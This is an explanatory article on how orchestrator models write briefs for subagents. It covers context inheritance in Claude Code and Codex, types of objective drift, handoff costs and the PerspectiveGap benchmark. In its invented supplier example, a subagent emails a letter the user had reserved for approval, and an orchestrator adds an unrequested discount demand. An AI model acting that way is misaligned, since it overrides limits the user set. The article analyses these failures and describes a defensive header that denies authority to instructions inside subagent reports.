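# How objectives change when an orchestrator model writes briefs for its subagents

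## How an orchestrator passes work to a subagent

An orchestrator is an instance of a language model that receives a user's request, divides the work, and writes instructions for other instances, called subagents. Both are agents, meaning that they use tools such as a search engine or a database connection in a loop until they have finished. They may run on the same model, but they differ in context, the text that an instance can see while it works. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* uses the usual name for this arrangement, the orchestrator-subagent pattern.

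A brief is the set of instructions an orchestrator writes for one subagent. The subagent usually receives the orchestrator's restatement of the user's request, not the request itself. If the two differ, the subagent can follow the brief exactly and still deliver the wrong thing.

An invented request will serve as the example throughout. A purchasing manager types:

> Compare our three largest suppliers' delivery records for 2025 and 2026 and draft a letter to the worst performer. Use only the contract database. Send nothing. I need this for the January renewal decision.

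### One delegation, step by step

The orchestrator's context contains the request along with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, and any files the orchestrator has read. If the manager mentioned ten minutes earlier that one supplier changed its name in 2025, the context includes that too.

Next the orchestrator plans. It could start one subagent per supplier, give the comparison to one subagent and the letter to another, or do the whole job itself. In this example, it decides to hand the whole job to one subagent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that also saves its plan to a separate memory, to keep the plan from being lost when the software cuts off a context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text).

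The orchestrator then writes the brief by calling a tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, the tool is called Agent and takes the brief as a string of text. Anthropic explains that even when a user picks a particular subagent by name, the user's full message still goes to Claude, which writes the subagent's task prompt from it. This step is a handoff, the point at which one agent's text becomes another agent's instructions or working context.

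The software now starts a new model instance with the brief as its task. The subagent queries the database, works out which supplier did worst and writes a letter. Its searches and intermediate results stay in its own context. If the brief omits a detail, such as which years to compare, an ordinary Claude Code subagent cannot ask the user, because Claude Code doesn't give it the tool to do so. If it has a messaging tool, it can ask the orchestrator; otherwise it has to choose. The manager can open the subagent's transcript and type a correction, but she would first have to know that something was missing.

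When the subagent finishes, only its last message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarise it again before the manager reads anything. Claude Code attaches a header to this report stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user, so a line such as "the manager has agreed to send this" does not count as the manager's agreement. The orchestrator still has the original request in its context and could check the report against it, which the subagent could not do because it had only the brief.

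### What reaches the subagent in Claude Code and Codex

As of November 2026, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts without the user's conversation, the files the orchestrator has read or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own programs on the same software, states that the prompt string is the only content the parent passes to the subagent. The orchestrator therefore has to include in that string any file paths, error messages, earlier decisions and details, such as the supplier's change of name, that the subagent needs.

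The new context is not empty, though. It also holds:

- the subagent's own system prompt, with details of its surroundings such as the working directory;
- definitions of the tools it may use;
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository, if there is one;
- the full text of any skills (packaged instructions) that the subagent's definition names;
- the CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep standing instructions for a project.

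If a firm puts a constraint such as "take supplier figures only from the contract database" in its CLAUDE.md, most subagents will receive it whatever the brief contains. If a manager types the same rule into the conversation instead, subagents will receive it only if the brief includes it. The built-in subagents for exploring code, planning and fetching web pages start without CLAUDE.md. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule these subagents need when asking Claude to delegate, but Claude still has to include it in the brief.

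Forks in Claude Code are an exception. A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, including the exact wording of the manager's request, along with the parent's system prompt, tools and model. Since version 2.1.302, Claude has been able to start forks on its own initiative without any configuration. But if Claude starts a subagent without naming a type, the default is normally a general-purpose subagent, which starts without the earlier conversation.

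It is less clear whether subagents inherit the conversation in Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, describes how Codex starts subagents, routes follow-up instructions to them, waits for their results and collects them. It also gives the rules for permissions, but it does not settle the question of inheritance.

In August 2026, a contributor to *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, had Codex examine its own source code. The contributor reported that the newer version of Codex's multi-agent feature copies the parent's full retained history to the subagent by default, leaving out reasoning and the traces of tool calls, and that the orchestrator can ask for a narrower copy. The release notes of Trellis, a third-party tool that works with Codex, give the same default. The `fork_turns` setting is "all", and a call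 has to set it to "none" for a fresh start.

Both accounts say that a subagent inherits the parent's history by default, but they appear to disagree about whether that history includes tool calls. Trellis warns that the subagent can see the parent's calls for starting subagents and may wait for a subagent that is in fact itself. This is hard to reconcile with the other account, in which the copy leaves out tool calls. Neither account comes from OpenAI, and the version in use varies by model. A user in another forum thread, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, found in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra ran the newer version while GPT-5.6 Luna ran the older one. The best available reading, though provisional, is that subagents in recent Codex inherit the history by default.

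A November 2026 copy of OpenAI's guide to the similar feature in its API does not resolve the matter. It describes each subagent as having a bounded task and its own context, which could still be a copied conversation.

Whether the subagent inherits the conversation changes what a bad brief can do. A subagent that starts fresh has no second source for the user's wishes. A subagent that inherits the conversation has two statements of the job, which may conflict, but it at least has the means to notice. (Why anyone would prefer the fresh start is a question of cost and focus, which the next section takes up.)

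In both products, limits that the user has set in the software reach the subagent separately from the orchestrator's brief. A Claude Code subagent inherits the permission rules of the main conversation, and when a background subagent needs approval for an action, the prompt appears in the user's session with the subagent's name on it. Codex applies the user's sandbox (the limits on what the program may touch) and approval choices to each subagent it starts. If the manager's settings require approval for every outgoing email, that requirement holds however badly the orchestrator writes the brief. The software does not enforce her typed sentence "Send nothing" in this way, so it applies to a subagent that starts fresh only if the orchestrator includes it in the brief.

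### A faulty brief for the example request

Here, an objective is what the user wants done, with its scope, constraints, purpose and standard of success. The manager's request has seven elements. The tasks are to compare the delivery records and to draft a letter to the worst performer. The scope is the three largest suppliers and the years 2025 and 2026. Constraints are conditions on how the subagent may do the work, and the first is that it may use only the contract database as a source. The second, "Send nothing", makes sending a reserved action, which the subagent may not take until the user approves it. The purpose is the January renewal decision.

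Now suppose that the orchestrator writes this brief, also invented:

> Compare the late-delivery rates of our three largest suppliers and write a letter to the worst one, asking for a discount.

It reads well. A busy person glancing over it might well let it pass.

| Element of the request | What the brief does with it |
|---|---|
| Compare delivery records | Keeps it, narrowed to "late-delivery rates" |
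| Three largest suppliers | Keeps it |
| 2025 and 2026 | Drops it |
| Draft a letter to the worst performer | Keeps it, and adds a request for a discount |
| Contract database only | Drops it |
| Send nothing | Drops it |
| Purpose: the January renewal decision | Drops it |

The faulty brief keeps three elements of the request and omits four. Drift is any difference between the objective in the request and the objective the subagent receives, whether it comes from one rewriting or several. The faulty brief contains three kinds of drift, and a small change to it produces a fourth.

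**Omission** is drift in which the brief leaves out something the subagent needs. Without the years, the subagent may compare the last twelve months, or everything in the database. Without the restriction on sources, it may fill a gap in the records from old emails. Without "Send nothing", a subagent with access to email has no instruction against sending the letter. The brief also replaces "draft" with "write", which removes the hint that somebody would look at the letter first.

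Under this definition, leaving something out of a brief is an omission only if the subagent needs it. If the orchestrator had started a subagent only to look up one supplier's deliveries, leaving out the letter would have been a sensible division of labour. The purpose does belong in the brief here, though this is less clear-cut. The subagent could arguably count late deliveries without knowing about January, but it also has to write to a supplier whose contract may be about to lapse, and it could easily get the tone wrong if it didn't know that.

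**Sharpening** means making an open part of the request more definite in the brief. "Delivery records" could cover lateness, short shipments, damaged goods or wrong items. "Late-delivery rates" picks one of these and a way to measure it. Someone has to choose a measure before the suppliers can be ranked, and this choice may be a good one, but it can also decide who gets the letter. Suppose supplier A made 100 deliveries and 12 were a day late, supplier B made 100 and 4 were a month late, and the third supplier did better than both on every count. A is the worst by late-delivery rate, at 12 per cent against 4, but B is the worst by total days of delay, at roughly 120 against 12. The manager asked for the worst performer without specifying a measure, and the subagent cannot tell that the orchestrator added one.

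**Invention** means adding a fact, assumption or aim that the request and the available evidence do not support. The manager did not mention a discount. Such an addition presumably gets in because a discount is a plausible thing to want from a supplier that delivers late, but that does not mean the manager asked for one. If the orchestrator had read the contracts and found a clause that grants a price reduction after repeated delays, it could have reported the clause in the brief as a fact, but the manager would still not have decided to ask the supplier for money.

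Sharpening and invention can look alike because both add words to the brief that the user did not write. An addition sharpens the request if it is one way of doing what the user asked; otherwise it is an invention. If the manager saw "late-delivery rates" in the brief, she might say that she had meant something broader, but she would recognise her own request. She would ask where the discount came from.

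**Weakening** means keeping a constraint in the brief but wording it so that it no longer prevents any action. The faulty brief omits both constraints, but it would weaken them instead if it said, "Prefer the contract database, and avoid sending the letter unless it seems necessary." A subagent that couldn't find a record in the database could then look elsewhere without violating its instructions. It could also decide whether to send the letter, a decision the manager had kept for herself. Weakening is easier to miss than omission because someone who checks only whether the brief mentions the database and sending will find both.

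### Errors in the brief and errors in following it

Suppose the letter goes out to the supplier that afternoon. The manager sees one mistake, but it could have happened in two ways. The orchestrator may have left "Send nothing" out of the brief, in which case the subagent broke no instruction it was given. Or the brief may have included those words and the subagent failed to follow them.

Telling these two errors apart requires comparing the brief with the request, and then the work with the brief. The result alone is not enough to identify the error. A subagent with the faulty brief might still choose 2025 and 2026 because those are the only years in the database, which would hide the omission, while a subagent with a perfect brief might compare the wrong years. Both errors can also occur in one run. The comparisons therefore require the text of the brief, and Claude Code keeps each subagent's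 transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default.

A sensible subagent arguably does not email a supplier without an explicit instruction, so the subagent with the faulty brief seems to share the blame, but the brief was still incomplete. The two faults also need different remedies. Choosing a more careful model for the subagent might have prevented the email, but that subagent would still not have known which two years to compare.

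## What a short brief saves and what it costs

An orchestrator could paste its whole context into every brief, and a fork in Claude Code has much the same effect. Orchestrators usually compress instead, which means they express the request and its context in a shorter brief, with or without losing anything that matters. The reasons to compress are cost, parallel work and the effect of irrelevant text on the model that reads it.

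A model instance working in a loop processes its whole context again at every step, so inherited text costs money each time. As an invented example, suppose an orchestrator has built up 50,000 tokens of conversation and contract text. It starts three subagents, one per supplier, and each takes 20 steps. If all three inherit the 50,000 tokens, they process 3 million tokens in total, not counting anything they find themselves. If each gets a 200-token brief instead, the total is 12,000. Delegation is still not cheap. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another.

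Separate contexts also let the three subagents query the database at the same time, as long as none of them needs what another finds. Anthropic regards thoroughness as the main benefit of running agents in parallel, since together they can cover more material than one context could hold. But the extra computation often makes the whole job slower.

Anthropic warns that the quality of a model's responses can fall as its context grows. In its example, a customer support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, most of it irrelevant, when the agent needs perhaps 50 to 100. A subagent can read the history and return only the part the agent needs.

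### The information a brief can lose

Information theory gives a compact account of the cost. Write Y for the right outcome, here the comparison and letter that the manager would accept. H is the full context the orchestrator holds, and M is the brief it writes from H. The mutual information I(Y;H) is the amount by which reading H reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y, and I(Y;M) is the same quantity for the brief. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare the two with a standard result, the data processing inequality:

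I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;H)

The orchestrator writes its brief from H alone, so the brief can contain no more information about Y than H does.

The loss is I(Y;H|M), the information about Y that H would still give to someone who had already read M. To see why, count what H and M reveal together. Starting with H gives I(Y;H), since M adds nothing to the text it came from. Starting with M gives I(Y;M) + I(Y;H|M). Both counts must reach the same total, so:

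I(Y;H) − I(Y;M) = I(Y;H|M)

Suppose a subagent has to decide which period to compare and, without guidance, four answers are equally likely: 2025, 2026, both years, or everything on record. That is two bits of uncertainty, which the manager's request removes. A brief that omits the period loses both bits, and the subagent's best guess will be right one time in four. A brief that specifies only "more than one year" loses one bit, and the subagent will be right half the time. A brief that contains "2025 and 2026" loses nothing on this question, no matter how much shorter than H it is.

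Tran and Kiela get from information to error rates by arguing that an agent with H could do whatever a subagent can do with M, because it could write itself the same brief and follow it. So the lowest error rate achievable from H is never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

I(Y;M) measures what is achievable by an ideal reader who knows the orchestrator's habits. If an orchestrator wrote "prefer the contract database" whenever the user wrote "use only the contract database", and never otherwise, an ideal reader could recover the original instruction, but a real subagent would take "prefer" literally. The formula therefore captures omitted information well but can completely miss weakened instructions.

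Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*. They construct tasks in which a short message keeps all the relevant information and the full context leads to no errors, yet the agent reading the message does little better than a coin toss because it cannot use the information in that form. In their experiments, recoding messages without changing the right answer lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark and did not lower it on another.

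Measuring I(Y;H|M) directly requires the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, which nobody has for a supplier letter. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic cases. In one, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions. Because the cases are drawn from known probability distributions, the best prediction from full information is known exactly, and the study scores the agents' final answers against it.

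### What a subagent can find again

The inequality compares a reader of the brief with a reader of the full context. A subagent with database access is in neither position, because it can look things up. If the brief omits the supplier's change of name, the subagent may well find it in the contract database. But it won't find there that the manager wants nothing sent, or that she has a decision to make in January.

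How much a subagent has to look up depends on which facts the brief kept, so two briefs of equal length can require very different amounts of searching. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies the reports that specialist agents send to a coordinator. Briefs go in the opposite direction, but the same reasoning applies. In one of the paper's models, two providers must offer the same appointment slot, each offers only one, and the coordinator can check one named slot in one provider's record at a time.

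Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist may report a single digit. If both report the tens digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are enough. Each specialist conveys the same amount about its own record in both designs. Ao and colleagues also prove that reports chosen to complete as many plans as possible at once can make the remaining cases take arbitrarily more work to finish than necessary.

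*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) offers some evidence of what this recovery looks like in a working system. It studied an agent that diagnoses deliberately introduced faults from records of a Linux system's activity, and traced losses of information to the harness, the software that surrounds the model and decides what text reaches it. Over 720 runs, the largest prompt filled only 5.75 per cent of the context window, yet the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them. It kept a fixed length of each, so text near the end was lost. Among the truncated results, one field reached the model in 4.7 per cent of calls and another in 99.3 per cent.

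Results also went missing on the way back. In a separate campaign with 554 workers (effectively subagents), 98 sent no report. The agent writing the verdict could easily assume those 98 had found nothing.

Diagnosis was much worse for faults whose evidence lay in the field that the harness usually cut. To test whether the cut caused this, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness, then restored the cut with everything else held fixed. The agent named the right process in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it. The median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and the number of computations from 18 to 32, but the agent produced no more findings.

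The process at fault in those runs was the busiest one in the record, so the agent also found it in other ways. There might be only one way to find a less busy process. In a small replay where a less busy process was at fault, the repaired system was right in 3 of 6 runs and the faulty system in 0 of 5. Sehgal and colleagues leave open whether the cut explains the loss of accuracy. All of these results come from one harness and one model.

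The missing years in the faulty supplier brief are like the busy process, because a few extra queries may reveal them. The instruction "Send nothing" is like the quiet process.

### When the full context is worse

The inequality also assumes that the reader makes full use of H, which real models do not. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 100 arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. Each prompt began with an instruction to give the answer in a set format. The model got between 3.5 and 6 per cent of the problems wrong at every length, but the share of responses without the requested answer line rose from 0 to 25.5 per cent as the prose got longer. Of the 51 responses missing that line, 47 still gave the correct number.

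This result is awkward for delegation because a constraint typed early in a conversation is much the same kind of instruction. A subagent that inherits 60,000 tokens may fail to follow "Send nothing" even though the instruction is in its context. The result comes from one small model with its reasoning effort set to low, and larger models may well keep following such instructions for longer.

Xie and colleagues compared short messages with full context. The receiving model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to choose the next step in a task using its own limited view alone, that view plus the full context, or that view plus a message of at most 128 tokens written by a larger model. A step counted as correct if Qwen3.5-9B picked both the right target, such as a file, and the right action.

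| Benchmark | Own view only | With full context | With short message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools that keep state) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% |

On ContextBench, the full context seriously hurt performance and the short message helped. On ToolSandbox, the receiver already had most of the information it needed, and the message made it perform worse. But the ToolSandbox result covers only 72 steps and depends on which model wrote the message. When the 9-billion-parameter receiver also wrote the messages, it scored 91.7 per cent, so using a stronger writer was a disadvantage. With OpenAI models as both writer and receiver, short messages brought ToolSandbox scores to 99 per cent or higher. Whether to compress therefore depends on the writer and receiver as well as the task.

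### The handoff tax

Anchan and Sen combine the loss from summarising and the loss from a long context in one stylised model. They express reliability as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of success, so they can add losses over successive steps. The handoff tax is the extra loss an agent incurs by starting from a summary instead of the full workspace, after allowing for the difference in length.

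Suppose first that length has no effect, and that a step succeeds 90 per cent of the time from the full workspace and 80 per cent from a summary. The losses are −ln 0.90 = 0.105 and −ln 0.80 = 0.223, so each handoff adds a loss of ln(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12. This multiplies the chance of success by about 0.89, and five handoffs in a row multiply it by about 0.55. Handoffs bring no offsetting benefit in this case, so under the model's assumptions a single agent does at least as well on a task of any length.

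Suppose that length also affects the agent's performance, and that it would succeed 95 per cent of the time with all the workspace's information in a short context. With the same tax of 0.12, a summary gives it 95 × 0.89, or about 84 per cent. If the full workspace's length lowers the success rate to 90 per cent, the loss from length is ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, which is less than the tax, so the full workspace is still better. If length lowers the rate to 80 per cent, the loss is ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17, which is more than the tax, so the summary is better.

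Over a long task, a single agent's loss per step rises as its context grows, while the tax on each handoff is constant in the model. In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent reconciles a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. A single agent's failure rate climbs from about 1 per cent at the start to 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction. With a handoff tax of 0.02, a chain of agents that hands over after every transaction begins to outperform the single agent at a depth of 22.

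With a tax of 0.12, their formula puts the crossover at about 120, but handing over less often helps. At that tax, the best workload is about 11 transactions per agent. Two agents with 11 transactions each would complete a 22-transaction ledger without error about 58 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for one agent. This assumes the tax stays the same when a summary has to support more work, which may not be true.

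Anchan and Sen then tested the model on real runs, again with gpt-oss-20b. The failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 per cent in contexts under 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent in those above 36,000. The measured tax fell as the handoff notes got longer, from 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens to 0.015 for notes averaging 255. For the middle length, which they used in the main test, they estimated a tax of 0.036, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so they could not rule out a tax of zero.

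A chain of agents that handed over every five transactions reached the exact final balance on 64 per cent of 20-transaction ledgers, 18 per cent of those with 50 and 10 per cent of those with 100. A single agent did so on 49, 4 and 0 per cent. At 100 transactions, the single agent processed about 2 million prompt tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the chain. The model's predicted crossover was about 10 transactions, below the shortest ledger tested, so the runs confirm that the chain does better on longer ledgers but don't show where it overtakes the single agent.

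This is encouraging for short handoffs, but the ledger is an easy case. Each agent passed its own progress to a successor doing the same job, and the experimenters told it that the note had to contain the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. An orchestrator briefing a subagent on "the worst performer" has no such list. The tax also treats every failure alike, so a letter with the wrong year in it counts the same as a letter sent without permission. The tax resembles I(Y;H|M), but Anchan and Sen claim only an analogy, because the tax describes the agent actually running and the formula describes an ideal one.

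### One agent or several with equal thinking

Many reported gains from multiple agents come from systems that also do more computation. Tran and Kiela removed that advantage by fixing the total number of thinking tokens (tokens used for intermediate reasoning) available to each system. A single agent could use the whole budget in one pass, while the multi-agent designs had to divide it.

They tested four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions whose answers require combining several facts. The sequential design is the closest of their five multi-agent designs to a single agent. A planner splits the question into steps, workers pass messages forward and a last agent combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer independently and criticise each other. The table gives accuracy averaged over all models and both question sets.

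| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the multi-agent designs lead, but Tran and Kiela point out that no system produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over debate is under one point at the largest budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the standard single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up.

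The individual errors are more relevant to drift. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential system was right on 72. On the 124, the single agent's reasoning stayed much closer to the wording of the question, while the sequential system explored more widely and strayed from the question. On the 72, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning in 41.7 per cent of cases, against 12.5 per cent, or nine questions, for the single agent. In those nine cases, the single agent found the answer but left it out of its final response.

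Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with a mask or with random words, but the sequential system overtook it at 70 per cent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead at every amount they tested. This test is the most like a context full of leftover material, so the result gives little support to the argument from irrelevant text, at least for the amounts they added.

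These were text-only questions with no tools and a short context, so a separate context could save little. The budget also didn't count reading prompts. The comparison is good evidence against splitting up a short reasoning problem, but it has much less bearing on a subagent that must read a thousand delivery records and return one number.

### Full traces or separate contexts

The best-known case against short briefs comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. It assigns one subagent a moving background with green pipes and another a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second a bird that moves nothing like Flappy Bird's, and a final agent has to combine them.

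Yan thinks copying the original task into both briefs is not enough. In a real system, the conversation has usually run for several turns, the orchestrator has used tools to decide how to divide the work, and any detail along the way could affect how a subagent should read its part. He therefore wants agents to share full traces, meaning the whole record of what an agent saw and did. Even then, every action involves unstated decisions, and these can conflict when subagents work in parallel because neither can see what the other is doing. The bird and the background, for example, may still come out in different visual styles.

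His default is a single agent working in one continuous context. For tasks too long for that, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions, which he admits is hard to get right. So his design for the longest tasks also depends on a good summary.

Anthropic recommends isolating a subtask's context under fairly narrow conditions. The subtask should be well defined, with clear criteria for what to extract, and should generate more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task. The typical case is a lookup whose results need filtering. Anthropic also advises dividing work by the context it needs instead of by type, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. In one of its experiments, separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

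The two positions are closer than Yan's title suggests. Yan accepts that a subagent can usefully answer a well-defined question, as Claude Code's subagents did in June 2025, because the subagent's investigation stays out of the main agent's history. Anthropic tells developers to start with a single agent. Yan and Anthropic still disagree about how often an orchestrator can know in advance what a subtask will need. Both companies argue from experience with their own products, and neither essay includes a controlled comparison.

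Yan has since revised his view. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reported that Cognition had found arrangements that work, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. In one of these, a reviewer checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan thinks this is partly because a shorter context improves judgement and partly because a reviewer without the user's instructions can question a bad one. The coding agent then filters the reviewer's findings using what it knows of the user's wishes, so the agent that decides what to change has still seen the request.

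Delegation to subagents has worked less well. Yan found that a Devin managing other Devins tended to give overly prescriptive instructions and to write as if its subagents had context that only it had.

By either company's criteria, counting one supplier's late deliveries suits a separate context, since the records are bulky and the answer is short. Drafting the letter suits one less well, because it draws on the comparison, the purpose and whatever the manager said earlier. But the need to save context doesn't explain why a brief would omit "Send nothing", because the manager's entire request is only 34 words long. Most of H is the conversation and tool results around that request, and an orchestrator can leave out nearly all of that material while still passing on every constraint she typed.

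## Information the brief leaves out

When an orchestrator writes a brief, it has the whole context available but must judge what a subagent without that context will need.

### Writing for a reader who knows less

People also find it hard to reason as if they didn't know something they know, a difficulty economists named the curse of knowledge in 1989. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) groups it under "common-ground overestimation", the mistaken belief that the other party shares one's background. The taxonomy lists this separately from failing to take the other party's viewpoint when it is available. An orchestrator could make either mistake. It might never consider what the subagent can see, or it might consider this and wrongly conclude that the subagent already knows about the supplier's change of name.

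The software does little to catch omissions. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal AI agents, points out that a correct specification depends on the orchestrator's wording and not on a typed contract. A typed contract would be like a form with fields for the time period and the permitted sources, and the software could reject it if a field was empty. The software can't check a prose brief this way because prose has no fields.

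This account fits Yan's complaint that managing Devins write as if their subagents shared their context, although in the same essay he credits recent models with a better sense of how to distil their context for collaborators. Models can also do well when a test asks directly what somebody else knows. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) repeats a psychological experiment in which an object moves while a character is away and the participant estimates where she will look for it. GPT-5 gave nearly 100 per cent to the answer that matched the character's belief, with no sign of the curse of knowledge, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reasoned less well. But nobody asks an orchestrator what its subagents know, so it has to raise the question itself, for each subagent and each item in its own context.

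An orchestrator may also omit information that it has not yet worked out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents explored small worlds with hidden rules and left notes of at most 300 characters for their successors. GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary notes contained 24 per cent of the facts about a world, although the designer had fitted all the rules into a note of the same length. Likewise, an orchestrator that has not yet opened the contract database cannot warn its subagents that two suppliers record late deliveries differently.

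### How PerspectiveGap tests briefs

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what each subagent needs. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six subagents and supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information in shuffled order. The model under test acts as the orchestrator and must send each fragment to the right subagents. The answer key follows a need-only rule, under which each subagent receives exactly the fragments it needs for its stated job. The prompt tells the model about this rule.

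In one scenario, five agents solve optimisation problems by developing theory and code side by side. A theorist and a coder each write a file, two reviewers judge the files, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. The theorist, coder and reviewers all need the problem description and the instruction to report back after every turn. The dispatcher needs neither because it only receives those reports, and its only fragment in the key is the rule for taking turns. The key contains 20 placements across the team, where a placement is one fragment in one role's prompt.

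Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on using consistent tag names when writing prompts. This advice may help the orchestrator write the brief but is no use to any subagent, so an orchestrator that passes it on has failed to separate what it needs from what the subagent needs.

Sun and colleagues gave 33 commercial models from 10 companies two tasks with the same fragments. In role-fragment assignment, each model only listed the numbers of the fragments each role should get. In free-form prompt writing, it wrote the prompts themselves. The models did both tasks on two shuffles of each scenario, which gave 14,520 responses.

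A program scores the written prompts by checking for each fragment's distinctive wording, meaning the words and two- and three-word phrases that set it apart from the other fragments in the scenario. A required fragment counts as present if the role's prompt contains at least 70 per cent of this wording. A fragment that the role should not receive counts as absent only if the prompt contains less than 30 per cent. A prompt that includes half of a fragment's distinctive wording therefore fails either test. On 716 sample judgements, the program agreed with human annotators 712 times.

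### Scoring the faulty supplier brief

Let K be the number of placements a response gets right, M the number it misses and A the number it adds. Sun and colleagues define four measures:

- **Required coverage** is K/(K + M), the share of needed information that arrived.
- **Boundary precision** is K/(K + A), the share of delivered information that belonged there.
- **Net match** is (K − A − M)/(K + M), or zero if that is negative.
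- **Strict pass** is 1 if M and A are both zero, and 0 otherwise.

Now treat the seven elements of the manager's request as seven fragments. The faulty brief keeps three, misses four and adds one, the discount.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required coverage | 3/7 | 43% |
| Boundary precision | 3/4 | 75% |
| Net match | (3 − 1 − 4)/7 = −2/7 | 0 |
| Strict pass | M and A are not zero | 0 |

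If the orchestrator restored the four missing elements but kept the discount, the brief would still not pass, although coverage would rise to 100 per cent, precision to 88 per cent and net match to 86 per cent.

These figures give every element the same weight, so losing "Send nothing" counts no more than losing the years. They also count "late-delivery rates" as kept, even though it narrows what the manager asked for. The calculation also makes the method look better than PerspectiveGap's own program would, because that program searches only for the scenario's fragments and would miss a discount that the orchestrator had made up.

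### What the 33 models left out

The average combined pass rate, which weights the two tasks equally, was 17.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate at 62.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7. The table gives pass rates and required coverage for some of the models, and its last row averages the published figures for all 33.

| Model | Pass, assignment | Pass, writing | Coverage, assignment | Coverage, writing |
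|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% | 16.4% | 94.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9% | 25.5% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
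| Average of 33 models | 18.6% | 15.8% | 84.6% | 80.2% |

The pass rates are much lower than the coverage because a single error in any role fails the whole response. In the scenario with 20 placements, a model that got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time. To pass, it would also have to avoid adding anything. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered about 95 per cent of what the roles needed and passed about 14 per cent of the time. Which figure matters more depends on what is in the other 5 per cent, since a missing "Send nothing" could lose the manager a supplier, while a missing formatting tip would only be a nuisance.

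Sun and colleagues also report leakage, which counts unneeded additions per scenario but is easy to misread because they express it as a percentage. If a model gives two unneeded fragments to one role and three to another, that is five leaks, or 500 per cent for that scenario. The average of 217.9 per cent on the assignment task means about 2.2 unneeded placements per scenario, and GPT-5.5's 49.1 per cent means about one in every two scenarios. The distractor alone accounted for 71.6 points of the average. When Sun and colleagues gave six models three distractors per scenario instead of one, overall leakage rose to an average of 122.3 per cent for that group, which suggests that orchestrators with a lot of leftover material in their context may leak more.

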